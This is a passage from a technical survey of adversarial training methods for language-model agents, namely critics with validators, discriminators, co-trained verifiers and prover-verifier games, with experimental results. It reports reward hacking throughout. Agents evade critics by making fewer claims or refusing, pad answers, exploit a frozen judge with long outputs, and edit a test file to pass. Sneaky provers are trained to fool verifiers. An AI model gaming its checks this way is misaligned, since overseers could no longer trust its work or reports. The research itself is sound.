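Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to minimise

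loss = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Δ⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio between the preferred text's probability under the model in training and its probability under a reference copy. Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected text, and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The reference copy is updated after each round. DPO needs both a preferred and a rejected text, so if all ten biographies of a person pass, or all ten fail, the agent learns nothing from them in that round. More accusations per biography widen the critic's search but leave fewer biographies that pass. *RLAC* uses DPO because it is simple, but other reinforcement-learning algorithms would also work.

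With 120 people in the training set, a round takes 120 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 checks. Sixteen rounds take 76,800, which is the total for the largest biography run.

For code, the critic writes an input that it expects to break the agent's program. It doesn't have to predict the correct output, because the validator runs both the agent's program and a reference solution on the input and compares the results. A crash also counts as a fault. Neither the agent nor the critic sees the reference solution.

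The training problems came without solutions, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. A reference solution with the same bug as the agent's program would hide that bug. But the average benchmark score barely changed when GPT-4o wrote the solutions instead (56.5 rather than 56.6), so bugs shared within one model family probably weren't inflating the result.

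Two examples in the paper show what the critic learns. One program was supposed to resize a drawing canvas. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, which it handled correctly, while the trained critic tested it on a filled canvas and the program erased the drawing. In a biography of the theologian Amina Wadud, the untrained critic challenged the true statement that she is an Islamic scholar based in the United States. The trained critic challenged the false claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The prayer took place in a church hall.

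### Results on biographies and code

The main comparison is with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every claim in every text and also trains by DPO. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who weren't in the training set.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
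| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better with less than a fifth of the checks, although its biographies had slightly fewer correct claims. The agent's score fell slightly at first, to 0.641, because the untrained critic often flagged trivial or nonexistent faults.

The researchers repeated the experiment three times on the smaller Qwen3-4B. RLAC's accuracy averaged 0.831 and exhaustive checking's averaged 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The two methods produced almost the same number of correct claims. On articles about medical conditions, where the untrained model already scored 0.909, RLAC reached 0.955 and exhaustive checking 0.945. RLAC's advantage in accuracy is therefore fairly consistent but small, and its reduction in checks is much larger.

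Some of that saving may have little to do with the critic. The experiments don't include an agent trained by checking four randomly chosen claims per biography. In a typical biography by the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, four random claims would include at least one false one about 84 per cent of the time. By the end of training, with only 3 false claims among 27, the figure would be about 39 per cent. A good critic should therefore matter most late in training, when errors are rare. The count of checks also leaves out the computation needed to train and run the critic, which is a second model the same size as the agent.

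The same FactScore component supplied the reward and graded the final biographies, so these scores can't serve as a hidden check.

The code benchmarks are more independent because they have their own tests. RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base from 50.8 to 53.2, while AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs for passing the dataset's existing tests, raised it to 52.3. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, RLAC scored 56.6 and AceCoder-Rule scored 55.9. These margins are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the code scores vary across repeated runs. AceCoder-Rule also did better than RLAC on some benchmarks, including both versions of BigCodeBench-Instruct with the base model.

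But RLAC trained on only 2,000 problems, compared with about 22,000 for AceCoder-Rule, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Unit tests take little compute, so running fewer of them matters less than running fewer checks would for biographies. The critic's ability to write tests the dataset lacks is more useful.

### Freezing the critic and randomising the validator

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels in one run and stopped training the critic in another. Both runs used Qwen3-4B and eight-sentence biographies.

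| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random validator labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Adapting critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

With random labels, the agent ended slightly below where it started, so it gained nothing from the extra training or the critic's accusations alone. The other runs must have improved because the verdicts were correct. Random labels are an extreme case, though, and the experiment doesn't show how many wrong verdicts the method can tolerate.

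It's unclear which critic leads to better precision. The frozen critic's lead of 0.008 in FactScore is only half the standard deviation across repeated runs, and the adapting critic's three-run average of 0.831 is higher than either score in the table. The evidence for a difference in correct claims is much stronger. The adapting critic's agent wrote 3.8 more of them per biography, and that count varied by only about 0.3 between runs.

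Those extra claims came with about one extra false claim, so roughly 78 per cent of the added material was true. This is below the 82.5 per cent average of the frozen critic's agent, so adding it lowers the FactScore.

A rough calculation suggests that the frozen critic had become almost useless. Late in training, about 19 per cent of the claims it flagged were false, and about 17.5 per cent of all the claims in its agent's test biographies were false. It could have done nearly as well by picking claims at random. For the adapting critic, the corresponding figures were about 40 and 18 per cent. (The flagged claims come from training and the biographies from the test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

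The code experiment showed a similar pattern. At first, 42.3 per cent of the frozen critic's tests exposed a real bug, but within three rounds this fell to 33.9 per cent. Its tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the agent avoided them by simplifying or shortening its programs without fixing the underlying bugs. The adapting critic's rate stayed above 39 per cent.

On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the agent's score rose from 91.5 to 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic and to 93.3 per cent with the adapting one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the agents trained with the two critics differ by two problems. The falling detection rate is better evidence for training the critic than the benchmark scores are.

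### Other critics and other validators

A critic can also earn partial credit for writing usable tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained a coding agent against a critic that writes five tests at a time, each with an input and a predicted answer. The validator runs the tests on a known solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat one another, and corrects wrong predicted answers. The critic's reward is

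½V + ½ × (P_old − P_new + 1)/2,

where V is the share of its tests that were valid as written, P_old is the agent's pass rate on tests it failed in earlier rounds, and P_new is its pass rate on the new tests. If every test is valid and the agent passes 80 per cent of the old ones and 40 per cent of the new ones, the critic earns 0.85. With valid but trivial tests that the agent always passes, it earns 0.70. More weight on validity would shrink this difference and encourage easy tests, while less weight would encourage broken ones.

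The agent's reward also counts the old tests, so it can't gain much by fixing one bug and bringing back another. The critic reads the agent's code before writing its tests, which is safe only because they are separate models. If one model did both jobs, it could earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own programs. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method matched or beat training on human-written tests. However, it needs a correct solution to every training problem.

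Many tasks have answers that can't be checked by running a solution or looking up a fact. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tried RLAC on recognising sentiment, humour and intentions, and on following a user's preferences. They used a frozen copy of the agent's starting model as the validator. Averaged over three runs, RLAC raised the score by 10.6 points on preferences, 2.3 on sentiment and 1.5 on intentions, but lowered it by 1.2 on humour.

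The weak validator is probably only part of the reason. The researchers' own method used the same frozen model to check evidence and improved on all four tasks, including by 6.4 points on humour. It compares the agent's candidate answers in pairs and combines the results of several tests for each pair, so a single wrong verdict has less influence. The researchers were also testing RLAC as a rival to their own method, and someone trying to get the most out of RLAC might have had better results.

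### Evasion by saying less

The agent trained against the frozen critic became more precise partly by making fewer claims. Adapting the critic reduced this problem in *RLAC*'s experiments, but the incentive to make fewer claims comes from the objective itself. If each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, a biography with ten claims is fully correct about 60 per cent of the time. With four claims the figure is about 81 per cent, and with none it's 100 per cent. Even a perfect critic would therefore reward an agent for cutting six of the ten claims when it had learned nothing new. *RLAC* limits the damage by asking for exactly four or eight sentences, although the number of facts in each sentence can still vary.

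*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this objective without a critic. An AI judge checked every claim in an answer, and the answer earned the main reward of 1 only if the judge found support for all of them. On biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that counted as fully correct rose from 5 to 44 per cent, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Refusals may account for much of the rise, because the trained model declined to answer about 30 per cent of the questions and the measure counts an answer with no claims as correct.

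This was only partly evasion. The share of claims that were true rose from 29 to 76 per cent, and the average number of correct claims per answer rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. Refusing is also better than inventing a life story for someone the model has no information about. But when the model answered questions about a document it was given, correct claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9 per answer, even though the document contained the facts.

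Caution also seems easier to learn than knowledge. When the researchers trained a second model, MiMo-7B, its rate of false answers to trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and its rate of correct answers started to climb only after that. A developer who stops training early may get an agent that has learned little beyond declining to answer.

Their reward already included a small penalty for thin answers, and they tried two alternatives. One gave the agent a bonus when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the agent's shorter ones anyway. The other rewarded a higher ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original. This made the answers longer, but they were the least accurate of all the options compared.

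If an agent earns reward for the number of true claims, it can also pad its answers with facts nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in early experiments at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their agent replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They built a reward with three parts,

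F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that are true, and W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight on detail and relevance. The table has their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

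| Reward | True claims (%) | True claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest share of true claims but the least popular answers. The relevance term fixed most of this problem, but the problem came back when detail had too much weight. Perhaps surprisingly, the agent trained on precision alone didn't write fewer true claims. The "+ 1" in the first term, included to avoid division by zero, may have helped, because it gives an answer with one true claim a score of only 0.5 and an answer with ten a score of 0.91. AI models judged relevance in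 both training and testing, and no people checked their judgments.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes reward hacking under rubrics that reward an answer for covering a list of points. It reduces this by also requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and factually correct.

*RLAC*'s biography critic can't help with coverage, because it is told to look only for false statements and gets no reward for pointing out that a major event is missing. A developer could add omissions to the faults the critic may name, provided the validator has a list of the events each biography should include.

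## Training a judge to tell the agent's work from human work

A discriminator is trained to tell the agent's work from a collection of human work, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its work for human work. The collection is the anchor, and the discriminator is both the opponent and the judge. It can detect habits such as ending every biography with the same kind of sentence. A critic with a validator can do little about these habits because they involve no false claim to look up.

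### The best possible discriminator

The discriminator reads a text x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. Let p_human(x) be the probability that the human writers produce that text and p_agent(x) the probability that the agent does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of texts from each, its training maximises the objective of generative adversarial networks, which is the sum, over all texts, of

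p_human(x) log D(x) + p_agent(x) log(1 − D(x)).

For each text the derivative is zero when p_human/D = p_agent/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_agent(x)).

A common reward for the agent is −log(1 − D(x)). It is close to 0 when D(x) is near 0, meaning the discriminator rates the text as almost certainly the agent's. It is 0.69 when D(x) is ½, and it grows without limit as D(x) approaches 1.

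Suppose 10 per cent of human biographies and 60 per cent of the agent's end with a sentence about the person's legacy, and the two sets don't differ in any other way.

| Ending | Human | Agent | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy sentence | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| No legacy sentence | 90% | 40% | 0.69 | 1.18 |

The agent's average reward is 0.56, and it can earn more by writing fewer legacy sentences. Against a fixed discriminator, it would drop them and earn 1.18 every time. A discriminator that keeps learning would then give legacy sentences a high score, because only humans would still write them. The two models settle when the agent uses a legacy sentence 10 per cent of the time. At that point, D is ½ for every biography and the average reward is log 2, or 0.69, which is the most the agent can average against an ideal discriminator.

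The agent therefore earns reward for resembling the collection, including its faults. If 3 per cent of the human biographies give a wrong date of birth, an agent that matches them perfectly will get 3 per cent wrong too. It also has no reason to do better than its examples, because if a biography is so good that no human in the collection would have written it, p_human and the reward are both close to zero. Real discriminators are less exact and may give an unusually good text a high score, but they aren't trained to do so. Developers often add a separate reward for doing the task to make up for this.

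### Stopping a music model from repeating itself

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to play chords under a melody as a musician improvises it. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note the chord will accompany. Its task reward combined scores from several models that rate how well the chords and melody fit together with penalties for breaking simple rules, such as playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

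With the task reward alone, the agent learned to play a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. The researchers then added a discriminator that compared the agent's chord sequences with those in collections of pop and folk songs. Its reward, −log(1 − D), had the same weight as the other rewards. Repetitive sequences earned less from the discriminator because they didn't look like human music, while realistic sequences that ignored the melody still lost task reward.

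The researchers updated the discriminator much less often than the agent. For the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, they updated it once every five steps, or 40 times. After that, they updated it only when the agent was fooling it, which they judged by whether the agent's average reward from the discriminator over the last three steps exceeded 1.0 (a D of about 0.63). This led to only 27 updates in the remaining 800 steps.

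The researchers measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord. Their diversity measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different chord sequences a model produces. The last two columns show results on a collection of songs that none of the models had trained on.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new songs | Diversity, new songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
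| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Task reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Task reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human composers | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity. Across three training runs, the gain was about 4.6 points, several times the variation between runs. Harmony improved by about 0.02, which was no more than its variation between runs. All the models scored far below human composers on harmony, but the comparison is harsh because a composer can see the whole melody. The supervised model's music was more varied than the human composers' on both sets of songs but fitted the melody worst, so extra diversity isn't an improvement in itself.

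Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the system with the discriminator the highest average ratings for matching the melody, adapting quickly and leaving them in control. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on a similar task reward, was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also learned from fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, and the musicians didn't try the version that lacked only the discriminator. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the discriminator's effect than the ratings.

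Other experiments showed that the method depends on the rest of the reward. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and didn't raise diversity. Without the rule penalties, the agent produced sequences that broke the format for writing chords, though no human example does. A discriminator given the melody as well as the chords also worked less well, with diversity of 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords from the training songs.

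### Rewarding work that is both correct and human-like

In the music study the agent could make up for a poor score on one reward with a high score on another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the rewards instead. Their agent earns

correct × D,

where "correct" is 1 if the work passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The discriminator trains only on work that passed, so it learns how correct human work differs from correct work by the agent.

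They use D itself as the reward because other functions of D cause trouble when multiplied. The table compares four that the researchers considered.

| Reward for resemblance | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −2.20 | 0 | 4.60 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9.95 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With the first, a correct answer that doesn't look human earns −2.20 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the agent earns more by answering incorrectly. The second and third avoid this, but a single very convincing answer can earn so much that training becomes erratic. D always lies between 0 and 1, and its average against an ideal discriminator is still highest when the agent matches the human work.

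The first experiment involved fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. Human programmers usually change a few characters or lines. An agent trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. When the agent was trained with both the tests and the discriminator, its accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about as high as with the tests alone, and its edits stayed close to human ones in size. The discriminator on its own taught the agent to make small edits but didn't improve its bug fixing. Judging whether an edit works requires understanding the program, which is harder than recognising that the edit is small.

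The second experiment used short stories from Reddit. Stories can't be checked with tests, so a story counted as "correct" if an AI judge preferred it to a human one. In the evaluation, a different and stronger AI judge preferred the agent's stories 22 per cent of the time after training, up from 2 per cent before. An agent trained only on the first judge's verdicts did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. About 30 per cent of its stories were overwritten, while almost none of the other agents' stories were.

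At first the story discriminator relied heavily on length, and the agent's stories swung between long and short in response. The researchers got steadier training by giving the discriminator a summary of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. Summaries are a useful way to control what the agent imitates, but the discriminator can't judge anything they leave out.

The third experiment gave the agent an easy way to cheat. The agent had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, containing the test, unchanged. The reward came from running the returned test, so the agent could pass by editing it. After supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on the test, the agent cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers. A KL penalty didn't help at any strength tried, probably because a cheating answer can share most of its words with an honest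 one. With the discriminator, the agent cheated about 1 per cent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them mattered here. A cheating answer with a D of 0.02 earns 0.02 when the rewards are multiplied and 1.02 when they are added. An honest answer that fails with a D of 0.5 earns 0 when they are multiplied and 0.5 when they are added. Under addition, cheating therefore earns about twice as much as an honest attempt that fails.

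The examples in this experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, not people, and 10 per cent of them contained cheating. An agent that matched them exactly would have cheated about as often, so the agent cheated less than the theory predicts. One possible reason is that cheating spread quickly when the agent discovered it around step 30, and the discriminator came to treat it as a sign of the agent's work. Once the agent had stopped cheating, it had no way to learn that occasional cheating would now look normal, because it no longer produced such answers. If most of the examples had contained cheating, the discriminator would presumably have encouraged it. Damani and colleagues don't expect their method to prevent reward hacking in every case, and they report that training remained somewhat unstable.

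### Learning correctness from examples alone

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports large gains in accuracy without any check on correctness. The discriminator receives an expert's answer and the agent's answer to the same question, in random order. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On maths tasks its reward is 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the discriminator's chance of picking correctly is below 55 per cent. The agent's reward is 1 if the discriminator picks the agent's answer and 0.6 for a tie.

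As the agent approaches the expert's level, a discriminator that has to choose between their work ends up guessing, and the agent's reward becomes mostly noise. Allowing the discriminator to declare a tie solves this problem. In one experiment, it came to declare a tie about 70 per cent of the time.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 2.0 per cent of problems before training against the judge and 54.4 per cent afterwards. Supervised training on the same expert answers reached 40.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers reached 57.7 per cent. On DeepMath, a harder and more varied set of problems, training against the judge improved a 7-billion-parameter model from 44.2 to 57.5 per cent, while training with an answer checker reached 66.2 per cent.

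The bug-fixing discriminator had no such effect on accuracy, probably for two reasons. First, Cai and colleagues' discriminator can work through a problem before giving its verdict. When the researchers removed this ability, it declared a tie every time and the agent stopped learning. Second, their discriminator sees the expert's answer. If a problem has only one right answer and the agent's matches the expert's, a tie is the natural verdict, so the method works partly like an answer key.

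That help is not available for poetry. The researchers used about 40,000 published poems as the expert work. GPT-5, which judged the results, preferred the 7-billion-parameter agent's poem to the human one 25.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for poems from the best alternative method. The rewards of the two models being trained rose and fell throughout. Cai and colleagues say it is important to find out when these swings reflect real differences of taste, since many styles of poem can be equally good, and when they reflect a fault in the training.

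### Imitating a stronger model

The examples don't have to be human. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its answers, not its internal probabilities. *TAD* (2026) applies the same idea to robots, with recordings of a teacher's movements as the standard.

Ye and colleagues' discriminator scores each answer and learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The student's reward is the score its own answer receives. When the researchers trained a student against a frozen discriminator, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the teacher's answers averaged 329. The researchers saw no such exploitation in more than 1,000 steps of training against a discriminator that kept learning.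 This is one of the clearest comparisons between a fixed and an adapting judge, because the two judges started from similar training and had the same standard.

But a much faster method may give the same benefit. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one answer to each question from the untrained student and paired it with the teacher's answer. After a short period of supervised training, they used DPO to make the student prefer the teacher's answers to its own old ones. This method needed no discriminator, matched or beat the adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons, and ran ten times as fast.

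The shortcut relies on the teacher's answer nearly always being better than the student's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it also becomes less informative as the student moves away from its old habits. When Cai and colleagues tried a similar method on DeepMath, collecting new answers for each of three rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model reached only 36.9 per cent. However, their expert answers contained no reasoning, so DPO gave the model little help in learning to reason. This may explain more of the difference than the missing discriminator. A developer who wants to copy the general style of a much stronger model should probably try the fixed pairs first.

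### Scoring higher than the genuine article

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a discriminator on reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Companies often hide the traces of their strongest models, so Wang trained an agent to read a question and its answer and write reasoning that could have led to that answer. The genuine traces came from the model Qwen3.8-Max, and the agent learned to write in the same style.

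The agent first learned from 10,000 conversations with genuine traces. The discriminator then learned from 10,000 matched pairs, each with a genuine trace and an imitation for the same question and answer, so it couldn't tell the two apart by topic. Wang stopped this stage once the discriminator gave genuine traces a probability at least 0.2 higher than it gave the imitations. More training might have produced a discriminator the agent could not fool.

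Wang then trained the agent and the discriminator together for five rounds, with 5,000 new traces in each. He used the traces that fooled the discriminator to train it, and the traces that failed as examples of what the agent should avoid. After each round, a separate AI judge, GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated how likely the agent's traces were to be genuine. Wang stopped when the judge's average estimate no longer improved.

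| Traces | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Agent before joint training | 0.54 |
| Agent after five rounds | 0.68 |
| Genuine | 0.66 |
| Agent, best of four chosen by the discriminator | 0.82 |

An earlier attempt with a discriminator smaller than the agent failed. Within a few hundred steps, the discriminator had learned shortcuts that separated genuine traces from imitations, even in pairs it hadn't seen, but the agent could learn nothing useful from its verdicts. Wang concluded that the discriminator should be at least as large as the agent. But size is probably not the only factor. The story discriminator that relied on length started as a copy of the agent, and Ye and colleagues got slightly worse results when they made the discriminator larger than the student.

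The scores of 0.68 and 0.82 are higher than the genuine traces' score, but this can't mean that the imitation is more faithful. If the agent's traces had exactly the same distribution as the genuine ones, any judge, good or bad, would give both the same average, so a real difference in either direction is evidence that the two differ. The 0.82 for selected traces suggests that they contain more of whatever GPT-6.1-SOL associates with Qwen's style than Qwen's own traces do. Someone who knew this could use an unusually high score as a sign of imitation.

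The same thing happens in the biography example. An agent that never writes a legacy sentence gets an average D of 0.69 from the original discriminator, while the human biographies average 0.64. The humans score lower because one in ten of their biographies ends with a legacy sentence, which the discriminator associates with the agent. An agent that is always typical can therefore outscore genuine work, which is sometimes untypical.

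The smaller difference, between 0.68 and 0.66, may be noise. GPT-6.1-SOL's score also helped decide when training stopped, so it wasn't a held-out check, and some of the agent's lead could come from stopping at a favourable moment. Even equal scores would be weak evidence that the agent's work matches human work, because a judge that gives genuine traces only 0.66 isn't very good at recognising them.

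Ye and colleagues' largest student also outscored its teacher, averaging 52.1 to the teacher's 51.7 when GPT-4o graded their answers. But the student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's, so a judge could have told many of them from the teacher's by length alone. GPT-4o may have scored the student's answers higher for their extra detail, or they may have been more helpful. Human raters preferred the student to its earlier versions but didn't compare it with the teacher.

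To find out whether an agent's work is better than the examples, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on resemblance to them. Wang tried one by training one new model on the agent's traces and another on genuine traces from Claude Fable 5, with the same questions and answers. The model trained on the agent's traces scored 68.3 per cent on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, and the other scored 64.6. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, they scored 59.5 and 52.4. These results are better evidence of the traces' usefulness than the authenticity scores are, but each comes from a single training run. The model trained on genuine traces had scored 66.5 on HumanEval+ earlier in training, then dropped to 33.5 before recovering, so a lead of 3.7 points at the end could easily be chance. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing, because it held at all five points where Wang measured it.

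## Training a verifier alongside the agent with known answers

A discriminator learns what good work looks like, but work can look good without being correct. If the developer has a set of problems with known answers, a co-trained verifier can learn to judge correctness directly, because it earns reward when its predictions match the answer key.

### A reward for being right

This reward encourages the verifier to accept correct solutions. If a solution has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p for accepting it and 1 − p for rejecting it, so the best verifier accepts whenever p is above ½. By contrast, a zero-sum critic never gains by accepting a sound solution, and it may gain from a spurious critique.

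The agent and the verifier can also both earn high rewards. If the agent solves every problem, the verifier earns full reward by accepting everything, while a zero-sum critic would earn nothing. This removes much of the incentive to invent faults, but it also weakens the incentive to look for rare real ones. When 95 per cent of solutions are correct, accepting everything is right 95 per cent of the time, and learning to spot the remaining errors raises the verifier's average reward by only 0.05. A zero-sum critic gets all its reward from those errors. Developers who use a verifier therefore have to watch the mix of correct and incorrect solutions it learns from.

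### Prover–verifier games

In a prover–verifier game, a prover writes solutions and a verifier checks them. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the game in 2021, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They wanted a strong model to write solutions that people could check, and they used a much weaker model as the verifier in place of people. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The tasks were grade-school maths problems with known answers.

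The game has two goals. *Completeness* means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. An ordinary agent is a poor test of soundness, because it isn't trained to write wrong solutions that look right. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained the prover to play two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover writes convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover writes convincing wrong ones. Each round has three steps.

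1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
2. The prover trains in both roles against the verifier's scores, on a separate half of the problems.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original weights and begin again.

The prover's reward depends first on how convincing its solution is. For each batch of solutions to one problem, the researchers subtract the batch's average convincingness score from each solution's score. Any solution with an adjusted score below zero earns −1. The others earn their adjusted score if they suit the prover's role and lose that amount if they don't. Here is an invented batch of four solutions.

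| Verifier's score | Score minus average | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | Wrong | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets its lowest reward for a convincing wrong solution, and a correct solution that fails to convince earns no more than an unconvincing wrong one. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role, but this worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. Discriminators that rely on length have the same problem.

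With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find convincing errors. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers. After the initial round, none of these could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps, but some could still fool a verifier with a thousandth until round four. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

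### The effect on human checkers and the cost in accuracy

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer, and people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on less optimised ones. Its solutions had grown longer, often solving a problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Length alone would make a solution harder to judge in 45 seconds, so the difference might have been smaller if people had had more time.

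Over the rounds of the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model had. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also tend to fool hurried people. However, the result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

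The helpful prover's solutions became clearer, but it gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. They tried a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, which splits the work between two models. A solver is trained for correctness alone, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the verifier and is penalised if it changes the answer.

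The solver in Kim and Lee's experiment got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9 per cent. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor result. They didn't test the translations on people. A clear translation doesn't necessarily show how the solver found its answer, because the translator only has to preserve the answer.

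### Learning to judge each step

If a twelve-step solution goes wrong at step nine, the agent can't locate the error from a verdict on the whole solution. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier that judges every step before giving its final verdict. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so the verifier gets its main reward when its final verdict agrees with the answer key, and a smaller one for following the format. It gets no direct reward for judging the steps accurately, but it learns to do so because checking each step helps it reach the right final verdict.

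In *RL Tango*, the agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Each of its K steps also earns 1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not, so adding steps doesn't raise the maximum reward. In the main experiment, the step rewards began with a weight of 0.1, which shrank towards 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training. The answer key always had most of the weight, so the experiment is evidence that a co-trained verifier can help an agent learn from an answer key, but not that the verifier could replace one.

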